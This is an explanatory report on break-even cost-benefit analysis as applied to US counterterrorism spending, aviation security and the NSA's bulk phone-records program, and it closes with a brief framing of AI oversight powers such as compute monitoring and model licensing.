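# Break-even cost-benefit analysis of security powers and its use for AI oversight

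## What does a break-even analysis ask?

Break-even analysis is a form of cost-benefit analysis used when nobody can estimate one of the quantities the comparison needs. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the analyst adds up a measure's costs and the harm it prevents, then compares the totals. In a break-even analysis, the analyst treats one quantity as unknown and works out the threshold value at which the benefit equals the cost. A new airport scanner, for instance, might be worth its cost only if it stops at least one attack every twenty years. Someone must then judge separately whether it would stop that many.

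US regulators have had official guidance on break-even analysis since at least 2003. The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart brought it into the debate over counterterrorism. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) argued that officials have a duty to spend security money wisely and to tell the public how limited the risk from terrorism is. They judged much of the spending after September 11, 2001 excessive. Governments now face similar choices about powers to oversee artificial intelligence, where forecasts of harm are even less reliable.

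### Expected loss and the benefit formula

A commuter leaves a $600 bicycle at a railway station where, without a good lock, thieves would take it about once every four years. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Over a long period, the loss would average a quarter of $600, or $150 a year. Economists call this average the expected loss. A lock that prevents 60% of thefts would reduce the expected loss by $90 a year, which is the lock's benefit. If the lock costs $90 and lasts three years, it costs $30 a year, ignoring interest, so the commuter should buy it.

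The general formula is:

B = p × L × r

B is the benefit in a year. The baseline frequency, p, is the number of harmful events expected in a year without the measure, here 0.25. The loss, L, is the money value of the harm from one event, here $600. The risk reduction, r, is the share of the expected loss that the measure removes (from 0 to 1), here 0.6.

An article on security spending in Nieman Watchdog, a journalism site, states the same product in words: the probability of a successful attack, times the losses, times the reduction in risk. For rare events, a yearly probability and a yearly frequency are almost the same number. They diverge when events are common, because a station can have thirty bicycle thefts a year but a probability cannot exceed one.

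A measure can reduce risk by making the event less likely or less harmful. A Slate article on homeland security budgets uses road safety as an example: a warning sign lowers the chance of an accident, and a crash barrier lowers the damage when one happens. The single number r covers either effect or both.

A percentage reduction in risk can mislead because it leaves out how often the event happens. In a village with one theft a century, the same lock still has an r of 0.6, but its benefit is only $3.60 a year. The absolute risk reduction, p × r, is more useful because it is the number of events avoided in a year, which is 0.15 thefts at the station and 0.006 in the village.

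Each break-even analysis needs to define the cost, C. For the bicycle lock, C is only the money spent. A regulation also takes up people's time, and OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), a set of answers from the White House office that reviews federal regulations, has agencies value working hours at roughly the workers' wage. A security power may also reduce economic output or intrude on privacy and liberty, and people dispute whether such intrusions can be priced at all.

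### Solving for the missing number

A measure breaks even when B = C, so any three of the quantities p, L, r and C determine the fourth. An asterisk marks the break-even value.

| Unknown | Formula | Result for the bicycle lock |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline frequency | p* = C / (L × r) | 30 / (600 × 0.6) = 0.083, or one theft every twelve years |
| Risk reduction | r* = C / (p × L) | 30 / (0.25 × 600) = 0.2, or one theft in five prevented |
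| Cost (the price ceiling) | C* = p × L × r | 0.25 × 600 × 0.6 = $90 a year |

The right row depends on which quantity the commuter doesn't know. A commuter who knows how well the lock works but not how often thieves strike needs p*. One who knows the local theft rate but doubts the manufacturer's claims about the lock needs r*. A commuter who is willing to assume values for the other three quantities can use C* to find the most that a lock is worth.

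Often both p and r are unknown. The break-even condition then fixes only their product, p × r, which must equal C / L. For the lock, that is 0.05 thefts avoided a year. A lock that stops half of all thefts breaks even at one theft a decade, and a perfect lock breaks even at one theft every twenty years. If thefts are rarer than that, no lock at this price can pay for itself. C / L is therefore worth computing first, because it gives the lowest p at which a measure could break even, without any assumption about how well the measure works.

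The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees US federal regulation, called this set of pairs a "break-even curve" in *Circular No. A-4* (2023). Its example is a pollution rule that costs $200 million a year and saves lives worth $190 million. The pollution also makes 100,000 people ill for an average of two days a year, but the agency doesn't know how many of those sick days the rule would prevent or what each is worth. To break even, the rule needs another $10 million in benefits, or $50 per sick day if it prevents all 200,000. Each day must be worth $100 if the rule prevents half of them, and $500 if it prevents a tenth.

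Passing the test means only that a measure is better than nothing. Suppose a heavier lock costs $60 a year and stops 70% of thefts. It passes, with a benefit of $105 a year, but it leaves the commuter only $45 a year better off, compared with $60 for the cheaper lock. The extra $30 a year stops only another 10% of thefts, and would break even only if thieves struck every two years. Agencies have to make the same comparison between versions of a rule. OIRA recommends that they ordinarily analyze at least three: the preferred option, a stricter one and a looser one.

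### Deaths, rare disasters and the world without the measure

Most security measures are meant to save lives, so L has to include deaths. US agencies value those deaths using the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) defines it as the extra cost that people would bear for safety improvements that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut a yearly risk of death by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The department stresses that this is the value of a reduction in risk, not a price on any particular person.

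The evidence comes mainly from wages. Employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, and economists estimate how much more after allowing for other differences between the jobs. The Department of Transportation averaged nine such studies to get $9.1 million in 2012 prices. After adjusting for inflation and rising incomes, its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) puts the figure at $14.2 million in 2025 prices. The department applies the same value to everyone, whatever their age or income. It limits the method to small risks, because willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion to the danger once the payment takes up a large part of someone's income.

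The value placed on a life can decide the result. In another invented example, a program costs the government $81 million a year and stops half of the attacks that would each kill 100 people and destroy $200 million of property. At $14.2 million a life, L is $1.62 billion, and the program breaks even if there would otherwise be one attack every ten years. In 2003 OMB endorsed values from $1 million to $10 million, and the bottom of that range is about $1.3 million in 2015 prices. At that value, the program breaks even only if there would otherwise be an attack roughly every two years.

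Multiplying p by L also assumes risk neutrality, which means treating a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 million. Most people are not risk neutral about their own affairs, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than the average payout. Government agencies, however, commonly use the expected value as their central estimate, according to OIRA. The usual defense of risk neutrality for governments is that a large state spreads any one loss over millions of taxpayers and faces many unrelated risks, so good and bad luck largely cancel out. This defense is much weaker for a loss too large for a country to absorb.

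Someone who rejects risk neutrality can still use the formula by giving L more weight. If the public would pay twice the expected loss to eliminate the risk of attack, the break-even frequency for the $81 million program halves, to one attack every twenty years. Mueller and Stewart (2015) extended their approach to deal with risk aversion in their book *Chasing Ghosts*.

The baseline causes more practical trouble than either of these assumptions. Both p and r compare outcomes with the measure to outcomes without it, which are not the same as outcomes before it. OIRA defines the baseline as the best assessment of how things would look without the proposed action, including changes in technology, behavior and other regulations. Under the 2023 circular, agencies use a baseline in which a growing harm continues to grow. OMB replaced the term "pre-statute baseline" with "without-statute" because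 the prefix "pre" suggested a date.

People can give a security measure too little credit or too much. A commuter who has used a good lock for five years and lost no bicycle cannot conclude that p is zero, since the lock may be the reason. But if the station installed cameras last year, and the cameras alone would deter most thieves, then a new lock deserves credit only for preventing the thefts that the cameras would not. Supporters of a new security power may give it too much credit by counting every foiled plot as a success for it, including plots that ordinary police work would have stopped.

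### Why regulators use the method, and what their guidance requires

In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart argued that judging whether a security measure justifies its cost requires considering the probability of an attack and how much risk the measure removes. These are the numbers officials most often lack. When US agencies proposed new document requirements for travelers entering by land from elsewhere in the Western Hemisphere, analysts turned to break-even analysis because the available data and methods could not support a normal estimate of the benefits. Similar gaps occur outside security. In *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025), Lisa Robinson, a Harvard specialist in cost-benefit analysis, pointed out that the analyses of many major federal regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some don't quantify the benefits at all.

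Break-even analysis makes the task easier because it replaces the question "how likely is the harm?" with "is the harm at least this likely?" A commuter who believes that thieves strike once every two to eight years doesn't need a narrower estimate. Even one theft every eight years is more frequent than the break-even rate of one every twelve, so the lock is worth buying. If the commuter can only say that thieves strike once every two to thirty years, the break-even rate falls inside that range, and the analysis can't settle whether to buy the lock.

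The 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's guidance to agencies, says they should do a threshold analysis, which it also calls a break-even analysis, whenever unquantifiable benefits or costs are likely to be important. The agency must work out how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs could be, before the rule's net benefits would fall to zero. It should also indicate, where possible, which unquantified effects matter most and why.

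In the 2023 version, OMB softened the instruction to say that agencies could consider including a threshold analysis. It also widened the test to cover the point at which a different version of the rule becomes the best one, and added the break-even curve. OMB described a case close to the subject of this report, in which an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophic event but not how much a rule would change its probability. The agency could then show how much the rule would have to reduce that probability to be worthwhile. OMB warned agencies not to give an impression of certainty where none is possible.

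According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 1, 2025. On January 31, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so in a memorandum of February 12, 2025, and its list of memoranda up to late June 2026 shows no later change to the circular.

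The 2003 version therefore applies now. It gives agencies a firmer instruction to do threshold analysis but less explanation of how to do it, and they can still draw a break-even curve. Agencies must also still weigh costs and benefits. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* notes that the administration left Executive Order 12866, the source of that duty, in effect while requiring agencies to repeal ten existing rules for each new one. The circular covers regulations that agencies write. Congress can create a surveillance power or a licensing system by statute without any such analysis, so in those cases legislators and critics decide how much weight to give the method.

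### Three powers over AI

Proposals for overseeing advanced AI include several powers of this kind. Compute monitoring tracks who holds or rents the chips used to train and run advanced AI, and what they use them for. Model licensing requires official permission to train or release an AI model. Developer reporting requires AI developers to disclose safety plans, test results or incidents. All of these powers impose costs now in the hope of preventing harms whose frequency nobody has been able to measure, and break-even analysis is meant for that situation. Can a test built for security spending also be used to judge these powers?

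## How many attacks would have to be prevented to justify US counterterrorism spending?

By 2009, governments in the United States were spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before September 11, 2001. Mueller and Stewart calculated in 2011 that this increase would break even only if the country would otherwise suffer 1,667 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses. Readers often misunderstand this figure, and it depends heavily on the size of attack the analyst chooses. The same method gives far more favorable results for some individual measures, such as stronger cockpit doors.

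### The 2011 calculation

The Department of Homeland Security had published almost none of the numbers needed for the benefit formula. Mueller and Stewart searched its documents and found one numerical estimate of risk reduction and no estimate of how likely an attack was. The department had often ranked targets by adding a score of up to 80 for vulnerability and consequences to a score of up to 20 for likelihood. Because the scores are added, an important building can rank high even if nobody will ever attack it, whereas protecting that building has no benefit under the formula B = p × L × r, which multiplies by likelihood.

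Mueller and Stewart therefore supplied their own numbers. Their cost, C, covers only government spending. By 2009, annual federal homeland security budgets were about $50 billion higher than in 2001, after inflation. To this, Mueller and Stewart added $15 billion for intelligence work on threats at home and $10 billion for state and local governments. They left out what governments already spent before 2001 because they wanted to know whether the increase was worth it.

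They had to assume the risk reduction, r. They supposed that the security measures of 2001, together with a more watchful public, removed 50% of the risk and that the new spending removed another 45%, for a total of 95%.

For the loss, L, they used $100 million. Al-Qaeda-style attacks outside war zones had usually done less than $1 million of property damage and killed few people, so a typical loss was in the tens of millions of dollars. Mueller and Stewart considered $100 million a high estimate for a small attack. Their example was the car bomb that failed to explode in New York's Times Square in 2010. The break-even frequency is then:

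p* = C / (L × r) = $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

That is more than four a day. The threshold is proportionally lower for larger attacks. In the table below, the third column uses Mueller and Stewart's formula. The last column is C / L, the number of attacks that the new spending itself would have to prevent.

| Type of attack | Loss | Break-even frequency with no security measures | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
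|---|---|---|---|
| Small bombing | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| Larger bombing | $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | about one a year | one every 32 months |
| Nuclear explosion at a port | $1 trillion | one every 6 years | one every 13 years |
| Nuclear explosion in Manhattan | $5 trillion | one every 30 years | one every 67 years |

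If the country would otherwise suffer one London-type attack a year, each dollar of the new spending would buy three cents of benefits. Of the attacks considered, only a nuclear explosion in Manhattan is costly enough that preventing a few a century would justify the spending. In 2001 Vice President Dick Cheney argued that officials had to treat even a 1% chance of al-Qaeda having a nuclear weapon as a certainty. Mueller and Stewart answered that the spending breaks even only if there is a 3.3% chance every year that terrorists have such a weapon and explode it in a crowded American city. They added that anyone who finds this likely should spend money on measures against nuclear terrorism, not tens of billions of dollars a year on general protection.

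Countries with smaller counterterrorism budgets have to prevent fewer attacks to justify them. Mueller and Stewart (2011) repeated the calculation for other countries in *Terror, Security, and Money*, the companion book to the article. If each attack cost $100 million, the United Kingdom would have to prevent 111 a year and Canada 42. The increase in British spending would also break even if it prevented just over two London-type attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart rejected that justification as well, since Britain had scarcely had two attacks or plots on that scale in a decade.

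### What the 1,667 attacks are

Many people mistakenly take 1,667 to be the number of attacks that the new spending would have to stop. For example, the Knowledge Problem blog post *Homeland security eroding your human rights without any benefit cost analysis* says that "we have to deter four attacks per day." Mueller and Stewart's own wording encouraged this mistake. In the 2011 article, they wrote that the measures would have to "deter, prevent, foil, or protect" against 1,667 attacks a year, and in Slate they wrote that the authorities would have to "foil more than four major attacks every day."

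But 1,667 is the number of attacks that would happen each year without the security measures. With an r of 45%, the new spending prevents 750 of them, or about two a day. Those 750 attacks would have cost $75 billion, the same amount as the new spending. Preventing all 1,667 would be worth $167 billion, more than twice the cost.

The baseline also has to be a world with no counterterrorism at all. In the 2011 article, Mueller and Stewart defined p as the likelihood of an attack without the new measures, which suggests a world that still has the old ones. In that world, the old measures and the watchful public have already removed half of the risk. The new spending removes 45 of the remaining 50 percentage points, so its risk reduction, r, is 90% and the threshold is 833 attacks a year. Both versions describe the same situation, in which the old measures and the public stop 833 of 1,667 attacks,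 the new spending stops 750, and 83 succeed.

In a summary of their book, Mueller and Stewart wrote that the spending would have to save nearly 11,500 lives a year or foil up to 1,667 attacks. The two figures are different kinds of count. The 11,500 are lives that the spending must actually save, because dividing $75 billion by 11,500 gives about $6.5 million, a value of a statistical life that they used elsewhere. The 1,667 attacks include many that the spending would not stop.

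Mueller and Stewart made the baseline explicit in their 2014 paper, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. The title of their main table refers to attacks that would occur "in the absence of all counterterrorism measures," and they explain in a note that a measure with an r of 50% has to stop only half of the attacks shown. Reading the 2011 figure correctly cuts the number of attacks to stop by more than half, but that doesn't justify the spending, because two attempts a day like the one in Times Square would still be far more than anyone has observed.

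### The 2014 version

In their 2014 paper, Mueller and Stewart kept the cost at $75 billion but changed the other two numbers. They now credited the new spending with removing 50% of the risk, and the old measures and the public with removing 45%. Their example of a modest attack was the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which they thought had cost about $500 million. The bombers killed three people and injured hundreds. The search for them lasted nearly four days, during which businesses closed and visitors stayed away. Boston's economy produces close to $1 billion a day, so a drop of 5% or 10% over several days is a large loss.

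The threshold is now $75 billion / ($500 million × 0.5), or 300 Boston-type attacks a year. The new spending would prevent 150 of them, the older measures and the public would stop 135, and 15 would succeed. For larger attacks, the paper's thresholds are 30 London-type bombings a year or three attacks like September 11 every four years.

The threshold fell from 1,667 to 300 mainly because the assumed loss per attack rose. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart treated $100 million as a reasonable figure for a bomb in Times Square, though they allowed that the damage might have been higher. In 2014 they thought $500 million might be about right for the same attack. That change alone reduces the threshold from 1,667 to 333, and the higher r lowers it to 300. Anyone who quotes a break-even frequency should therefore also state the loss assumed per attack.

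Mueller and Stewart still found the threshold implausible. In the twelve years after September 11, they counted 54 cases of Islamist terrorists planning or committing violence in the United States. The terrorists killed 19 people in all. Some plots would have done more damage without counterterrorism spending, but Mueller and Stewart doubted that many would have cost $500 million. Supporters of the spending can reply that it deterred other plots that nobody knows about, but that claim is much harder to check.

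Countries face attacks of several sizes, and the benefits of preventing them add up. As an invented example, if the United States had no security measures, it might suffer ten Boston-type attacks and one London-type attack a year, and one September 11 every twenty years. The expected loss would be $5 billion, plus $5 billion, plus $10 billion, or $20 billion a year. If $75 billion in spending halved that loss, the benefit would be $10 billion. Adding one nuclear explosion in Manhattan every hundred years would raise the expected loss to $70 billion and the benefit to $35 billion. The spending would still exceed the benefit, $25 billion of which would now come from preventing a kind of attack that has never happened.

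### Which assumptions favor the spending

Mueller and Stewart tried to choose assumptions that favored the spending, so that a finding against it would be more convincing. The clearest example is the generous risk reduction they assumed. Michael Sheehan, a former deputy commissioner for counterterrorism in New York City, wrote that the big successes after 2001 had little to do with the new programs. Passengers and crew overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square.

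Governments also tend to adopt the cheapest effective measures first, so later spending achieves less. Mueller and Stewart cite research on shopping centers by Tom LaTourrette and colleagues at the research organization RAND. LaTourrette's team estimated that having people report suspicious packages reduced the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances, which costs more and inconveniences everyone, reduced it by only 15%.

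The break-even threshold is high whatever the value of r. Even perfect security would break even only if it faced 750 attacks a year that would each cost $100 million. A defender of the spending who disputes the guess of 45% therefore can't lower the threshold below 750, while a critic who argued for an r of 10% would raise it to 7,500.

The cost estimate also favors the spending. In the book, Mueller and Stewart put the full yearly cost at $132 billion in 2009, but they used only the $75 billion from government budgets. The other $57 billion consists of:

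- $10 billion that private companies spent on security
- $4 billion in premiums for terrorism insurance
- $10 billion for the time that passengers lost to airport screening
- $3 billion for additional road deaths, because some people drove to avoid airport delays
- $30 billion in lost output and losses to consumers

Counting the full $132 billion would raise the 2011 threshold from 1,667 attacks to more than 2,900. That total still excludes any loss of privacy and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which cost about $150 billion in 2009.

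Some of the loss estimates could also be challenged as too low. The 2014 paper uses a value of $6 million to $7 million for a life. Mueller and Stewart acknowledge that Lisa Robinson and colleagues, in research for the Department of Homeland Security, suggested doubling that value for deaths from terrorism. Almost all of the loss from the 2009 shooting at Fort Hood, an army base in Texas, came from deaths and injuries, so doubling the value of a life could nearly double L and nearly halve the threshold for an attack like that. Deaths make up only about $20 billion of the $200 billion loss from September 11, so L would rise by about a tenth for an attack of that kind.

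An attack can also lead a government into a war that costs far more than the attack. Mueller and Stewart calculated that if each attack set off a war as expensive as the one in Iraq, security spending would break even by preventing about one attack every thirty years, the same rate as for a nuclear explosion in Manhattan. They thought the sensible response was to restrain overreaction. In 2014 they pointed out that security spending after September 11 had not replaced the wars, since the United States paid for both.

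### Cockpit doors, air marshals and body scanners

Even if total spending fails the break-even test, some individual measures may pass. Several airline security measures can be compared directly because they all aim to stop hijackers from crashing an airliner into a building. An early paper by Stewart and Mueller, quoted in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), compared hardened cockpit doors with the Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on some flights. The doors removed 16.67% of the risk for $40 million a year, while the marshals removed 1.67% for $900 million a year. Each percentage point of risk reduction therefore cost $2.4 million a year with doors and about $540 million with marshals.

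Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, added two cheaper measures: secondary barriers, which are light gates that block the way to the cockpit while its door is open during a flight, and a program that trains pilots who volunteer to carry guns. They set the loss from a successful hijacking at $50 billion. They considered $10 billion a plausible lower figure, based on the attack on the Pentagon, and used $100 billion, half the total cost of September 11, as the upper figure.

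To estimate r, they modeled airline security as a series of layers, each of which might stop a hijacker. They assumed that eleven layers before boarding, including intelligence work and checkpoint screening, each stop 10% of the hijackers who reach them. On board, passengers stop 5%, the crew 10%, other police officers 1% and the hardened door 75%. If the layers work independently, the share of hijackers who get past all of them is:

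0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.066

About 93% of attempts therefore fail even without marshals, barriers or armed pilots. Stewart and Mueller assumed that marshals would be on 10% of the flights hijackers chose and would always succeed when present. Marshals would then stop a tenth of the remaining 6.6%, or 0.66% of all attempts, which Stewart and Mueller rounded up to 1%.

The table also includes body scanners, which are meant to stop bombers, not hijackers. The threshold for cockpit doors uses the cost and risk reduction from 2008 and the $50 billion loss from 2013.

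| Measure | Cost a year | Loss per attack | Risk reduction | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened cockpit doors | $40 million | $50 billion | 16.67% | one every 200 years |
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | $50 billion | 5% | one every 200 years |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | $50 billion | 2% | one every 50 years |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | $50 billion | 1% | 2.4 a year |
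| Body scanners | $1.2 billion | $26 billion | 7.5% | one every 20 months |

Stewart and Mueller also tested a package with barriers on every aircraft, twice the budget for armed pilots and a quarter of the budget for marshals. This package would remove 5.8% of the risk. Keeping all the marshals would raise this to 5.9%, at an extra cost of $900 million a year. If an attack caused a loss of $50 billion, the extra spending would break even only if there were 18 attempted hijackings a year.

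These thresholds are as easy to misread as the 1,667, because Stewart and Mueller describe them as numbers of "otherwise successful" attacks but measured each r as a share of all attempts, including those that other layers would stop. The 2.4 hijackings a year are attempts counted as if the other layers didn't exist. To cover their cost, the marshals would have to prevent only C / L = 0.024 disasters a year, or one every 42 years. This makes the case against the marshals look weaker, but the barriers still rank ahead of them, since by the same measure they would have to prevent only one disaster every 3,700 years.

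Body scanners are a closer case. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) assumed that a bomber would have to get past ten layers of security, avoid being stopped by passengers or crew, set off the bomb, and do enough damage to bring down the aircraft. Under their assumptions, 9.8% of bombers would succeed without scanners and 1.2% with them. They allowed for a risk reduction of 5% to 10% and a loss of $2 billion to $50 billion.

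Stewart and Mueller used averages to calculate a break-even threshold of 0.615 attacks a year, or one every 20 months. They then ran simulations that drew L and r at random from their ranges, and found that a decision-maker would need to expect between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year to be 90% certain that the scanners were worth their cost. Only bombers who board at US airports count toward these figures, which excludes the shoe and underwear bombers, who both boarded abroad. The calculations left out the cost of delays and of travelers switching to cars. Stewart and Mueller thought that the marshals clearly failed the cost-benefit test and that the scanners were questionable.

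### The FBI's counterterrorism work

The FBI spends about $3 billion a year on counterterrorism, one twenty-fifth of $75 billion, so its threshold is one twenty-fifth as high for any given r and L. In the 2014 paper, Mueller and Stewart assumed that the FBI removes 90% of the risk. Its spending would then break even if between six and seven Boston-type attacks a year, or six or seven London-type attacks a decade, would occur without it. For an attack like September 11, the threshold is $3 billion / ($200 billion × 0.9), or one attack every 60 years.

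Mueller and Stewart conceded that some people might find this plausible enough to justify the budget. They wrote that others might see September 11 as an aberration, since it did about seven times as much human damage as any other terrorist attack in history. The calculation cannot settle that disagreement, but it does identify the attack frequency in dispute.

Assuming that the FBI removes 90% of the risk is very generous. In the same paper, Mueller and Stewart put the combined effect of all security measures and public vigilance at 95%, which would leave almost nothing for anyone else to contribute. If the FBI removes 50% of the risk, its budget breaks even at one attack on the scale of September 11 every 33 years. If it removes 10%, its budget breaks even at one every seven years.

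Air marshals and body scanners together cost $2.4 billion a year, nearly as much as all of the FBI's counterterrorism work. Mueller and Stewart thought the FBI was the better use of the money. Its agents can investigate any kind of terrorist plot and move quickly when threats change, whereas a scanner can find only what a passenger is carrying onto an aircraft.

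## What did the method say about collecting everyone's phone records?

Mueller and Stewart knew roughly what the FBI and the air marshals cost, so they could calculate how many attacks each would have to prevent to justify its cost. But the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, kept the budget of its phone records program secret, so they calculated the most the program could cost and still be worthwhile. Even under generous assumptions, that was at most $33.3 million a year. Mueller later estimated that the program cost more than $100 million a year.

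### What the NSA collected

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, let the government demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The NSA used it to collect billing records for phone calls throughout the United States. The records showed which number called which, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA could keep them for five years. The government reasoned that all the records were relevant if investigators might need some of them to search for terrorists. In *Secret without Reason and Costly without Accomplishment*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) pointed out that the same reasoning would cover everyone's bank, medical and library records.

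An analyst would start with a suspicious phone number and look up every number that had been in contact with it. Those numbers were the first hop, and every number in contact with them was the second. If each phone had 100 contacts (an invented figure), two hops would reach up to 10,000 phones, and nearly all of their owners would have nothing to do with terrorism.

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed the program in June 2013. He also revealed PRISM, which collects the communications of foreigners outside the United States under a different power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. People often confused the two and sometimes credited the phone program with what PRISM had done.

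### How much did the records help?

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that its surveillance had helped to identify or disrupt 54 terrorist plots or incidents. This is a different list from the 54 cases that Mueller and Stewart counted in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*. The NSA kept its list secret, but Threatpost, a security news site, reported that Alexander said only 13 of the cases had a connection to the United States, while 25 were in Europe, 11 in Asia and 5 in Africa.

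NSA officials testified that Section 702 surveillance had identified 90% of the 54 cases. Mueller and Stewart inferred that phone records had presumably played a role in about five, a rough number because both programs could have contributed to the same case. Some politicians still credited the phone program with all 54. Representative Joe Heck, for example, said in July 2013 that Section 215 had thwarted 54 plots, as ProPublica reported in *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence*.

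Only one of the five, a plot to set off bombs in the United States, seems to have been a serious threat, according to Computerworld's *Costs of NSA phone records collection program outweigh the benefits* (2014). Other surveillance had supplied at least some of the information that stopped it. Phone records played a major part in just one publicly known case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver who sent $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab in 2007 and 2008. Moalin wasn't plotting an attack in the United States, so his case adds little when the benefit is measured in attacks avoided. Mueller and Stewart suspected that officials had picked their best cases to describe to Congress.

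Other reviews reached similar conclusions. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues at the think tank New America studied 225 people whom US authorities had charged in terrorism cases, and found that the phone program had an identifiable role in at most 1.8% of the cases, or about four people. President Obama's review group found that information from the program "was not essential to preventing attacks" and that investigators could readily have obtained it in other ways. Whether they could have obtained it in other ways matters more than the number of successes, because a case that the FBI would have solved anyway adds nothing to r.

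In December 2013, Judge Richard Leon found the phone-records program likely unconstitutional and noted that the government had not cited a single imminent attack that the program had stopped. Eleven days later, Judge William Pauley upheld the program and wrote that its effectiveness "cannot seriously be disputed." In the Brennan Center's *Chasing Ghosts Talk*, a 2016 interview, Mueller argued from the two rulings that critics who talk only about privacy will lose to anyone who asserts that surveillance has saved thousands of lives, so they have to examine the benefits as well.

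### The $33.3 million ceiling

Threatpost reported Mueller and Stewart's ceiling of $33.3 million a year without the frequency, loss and risk reduction that produced it. The product of those three values has to equal the ceiling, so for any given loss we can work out how many attacks they were crediting the program with preventing. Using the losses from their other work, the table below shows how many attacks the program itself would have to prevent (p × r) to be worth $33.3 million a year, or the $100 million that Mueller later thought it cost.

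| Type of attack | Loss | Attacks prevented, to be worth $33.3 million a year | Attacks prevented, to be worth $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Marathon bombing | $500 million | one every 15 years | one every 5 years |
| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | one every 150 years | one every 50 years |
| September 11 | $200 billion | one every 6,000 years | one every 2,000 years |

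Crediting the program with preventing one Boston-type attack every fifteen years looks generous, since there is no clear case of an attack that it alone prevented. The last row is harder to dismiss, because a decade or so of experience can't show whether a program prevents an attack like September 11 once in a thousand years or never. Someone who believes that the program would stop one every thousand years would put the ceiling at $200 million a year, and the program would then be worth Mueller's estimate of its cost. The ceiling is therefore most convincing to people who already think that the program would do little against the very largest attacks.

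The ceiling covers the full cost, C, including the time analysts spend searching the records, following up leads and the loss of privacy. Mueller and Stewart didn't put a price on privacy, but any value the public places on it has to fit within the same $33.3 million, which is only about ten cents a year for each American.

Mueller gave his cost estimate in *What's the hang-up with collecting phone data?* (Marshall-Genzer, 2015), a report for the radio program Marketplace. He estimated what phone companies spend to gather and store their billing records, then added an amount for the NSA's analysis. The companies would keep those records anyway, so their spending is only a rough substitute for the NSA's and may be too high. If the estimate is right, the program returned at most 33 cents for every dollar spent.

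Some NSA officials had come to a similar view. According to the Benton Institute's *Before Edward Snowden Leaks, NSA Mulled Ending Phone Program*, top managers were circulating a proposal to end the program before Snowden's disclosures because some officials thought its costs outweighed its meager benefits. The proposal hadn't reached Alexander. After the leak, NSA leaders defended the program to Congress without mentioning the internal debate.

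### The cost of false leads

The cost of a surveillance program includes investigating the names its computers produce. In *Chasing Ghosts*, Mueller and Stewart started from a report that the US government follows up more than 5,000 terrorism leads each day. If each lead takes two days to investigate, that makes about 915,000 leads a year and well over 10 million since 2001. They estimated that at most one in 10,000 points to anything real. In the 2016 interview, Mueller mentioned a newer report of 10,000 leads a day.

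The number is so high partly because the FBI's director decided after September 11 that agents must follow up every lead. Agents had previously set aside implausible ones. Mueller described one email from the Philippines that ended with a villain's laugh. Its sender threatened to attack America unless it paid $999,999,999, and the FBI had the Philippine authorities visit the sender's parents.

These leads come from every source, including tips from the public, so most of them have no connection to phone records. But their number gives a rough idea of what a lead costs. If the FBI spent its entire $3 billion counterterrorism budget on 915,000 leads a year, each would cost about $3,300. At that price, the $33.3 million ceiling would pay for about 10,000 leads a year, with nothing left for collecting, storing or searching the records. A surveillance program can therefore fail the test even with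 cheap equipment if it produces too many leads about innocent people.

### The case for keeping the records

Defenders of bulk collection relied heavily on two examples. One was the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, in which the records helped the FBI look for accomplices. The other was Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who had phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen while living in San Diego. Defenders argued that a database of all American calls would have let the government discover that he was in the country. *Connecting the Dots* (Erwin, 2014) disputed both examples. The NSA was already monitoring the house in Yemen, so the government could have asked phone companies which American numbers had been in contact with it. If that is right, preventing even the most costly attack in the table would add little to the value of bulk collection, because a targeted request would have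 found the same call.

Officials also argued that bulk collection was faster, because agents with their own database can trace contacts without first meeting the usual burden of proof for a warrant. Speed could matter a great deal when an attack is days away, but it didn't matter in the Moalin case. New America reported that after the NSA linked Moalin to a number in Somalia, the FBI waited two months to begin an investigation and wiretap his phone.

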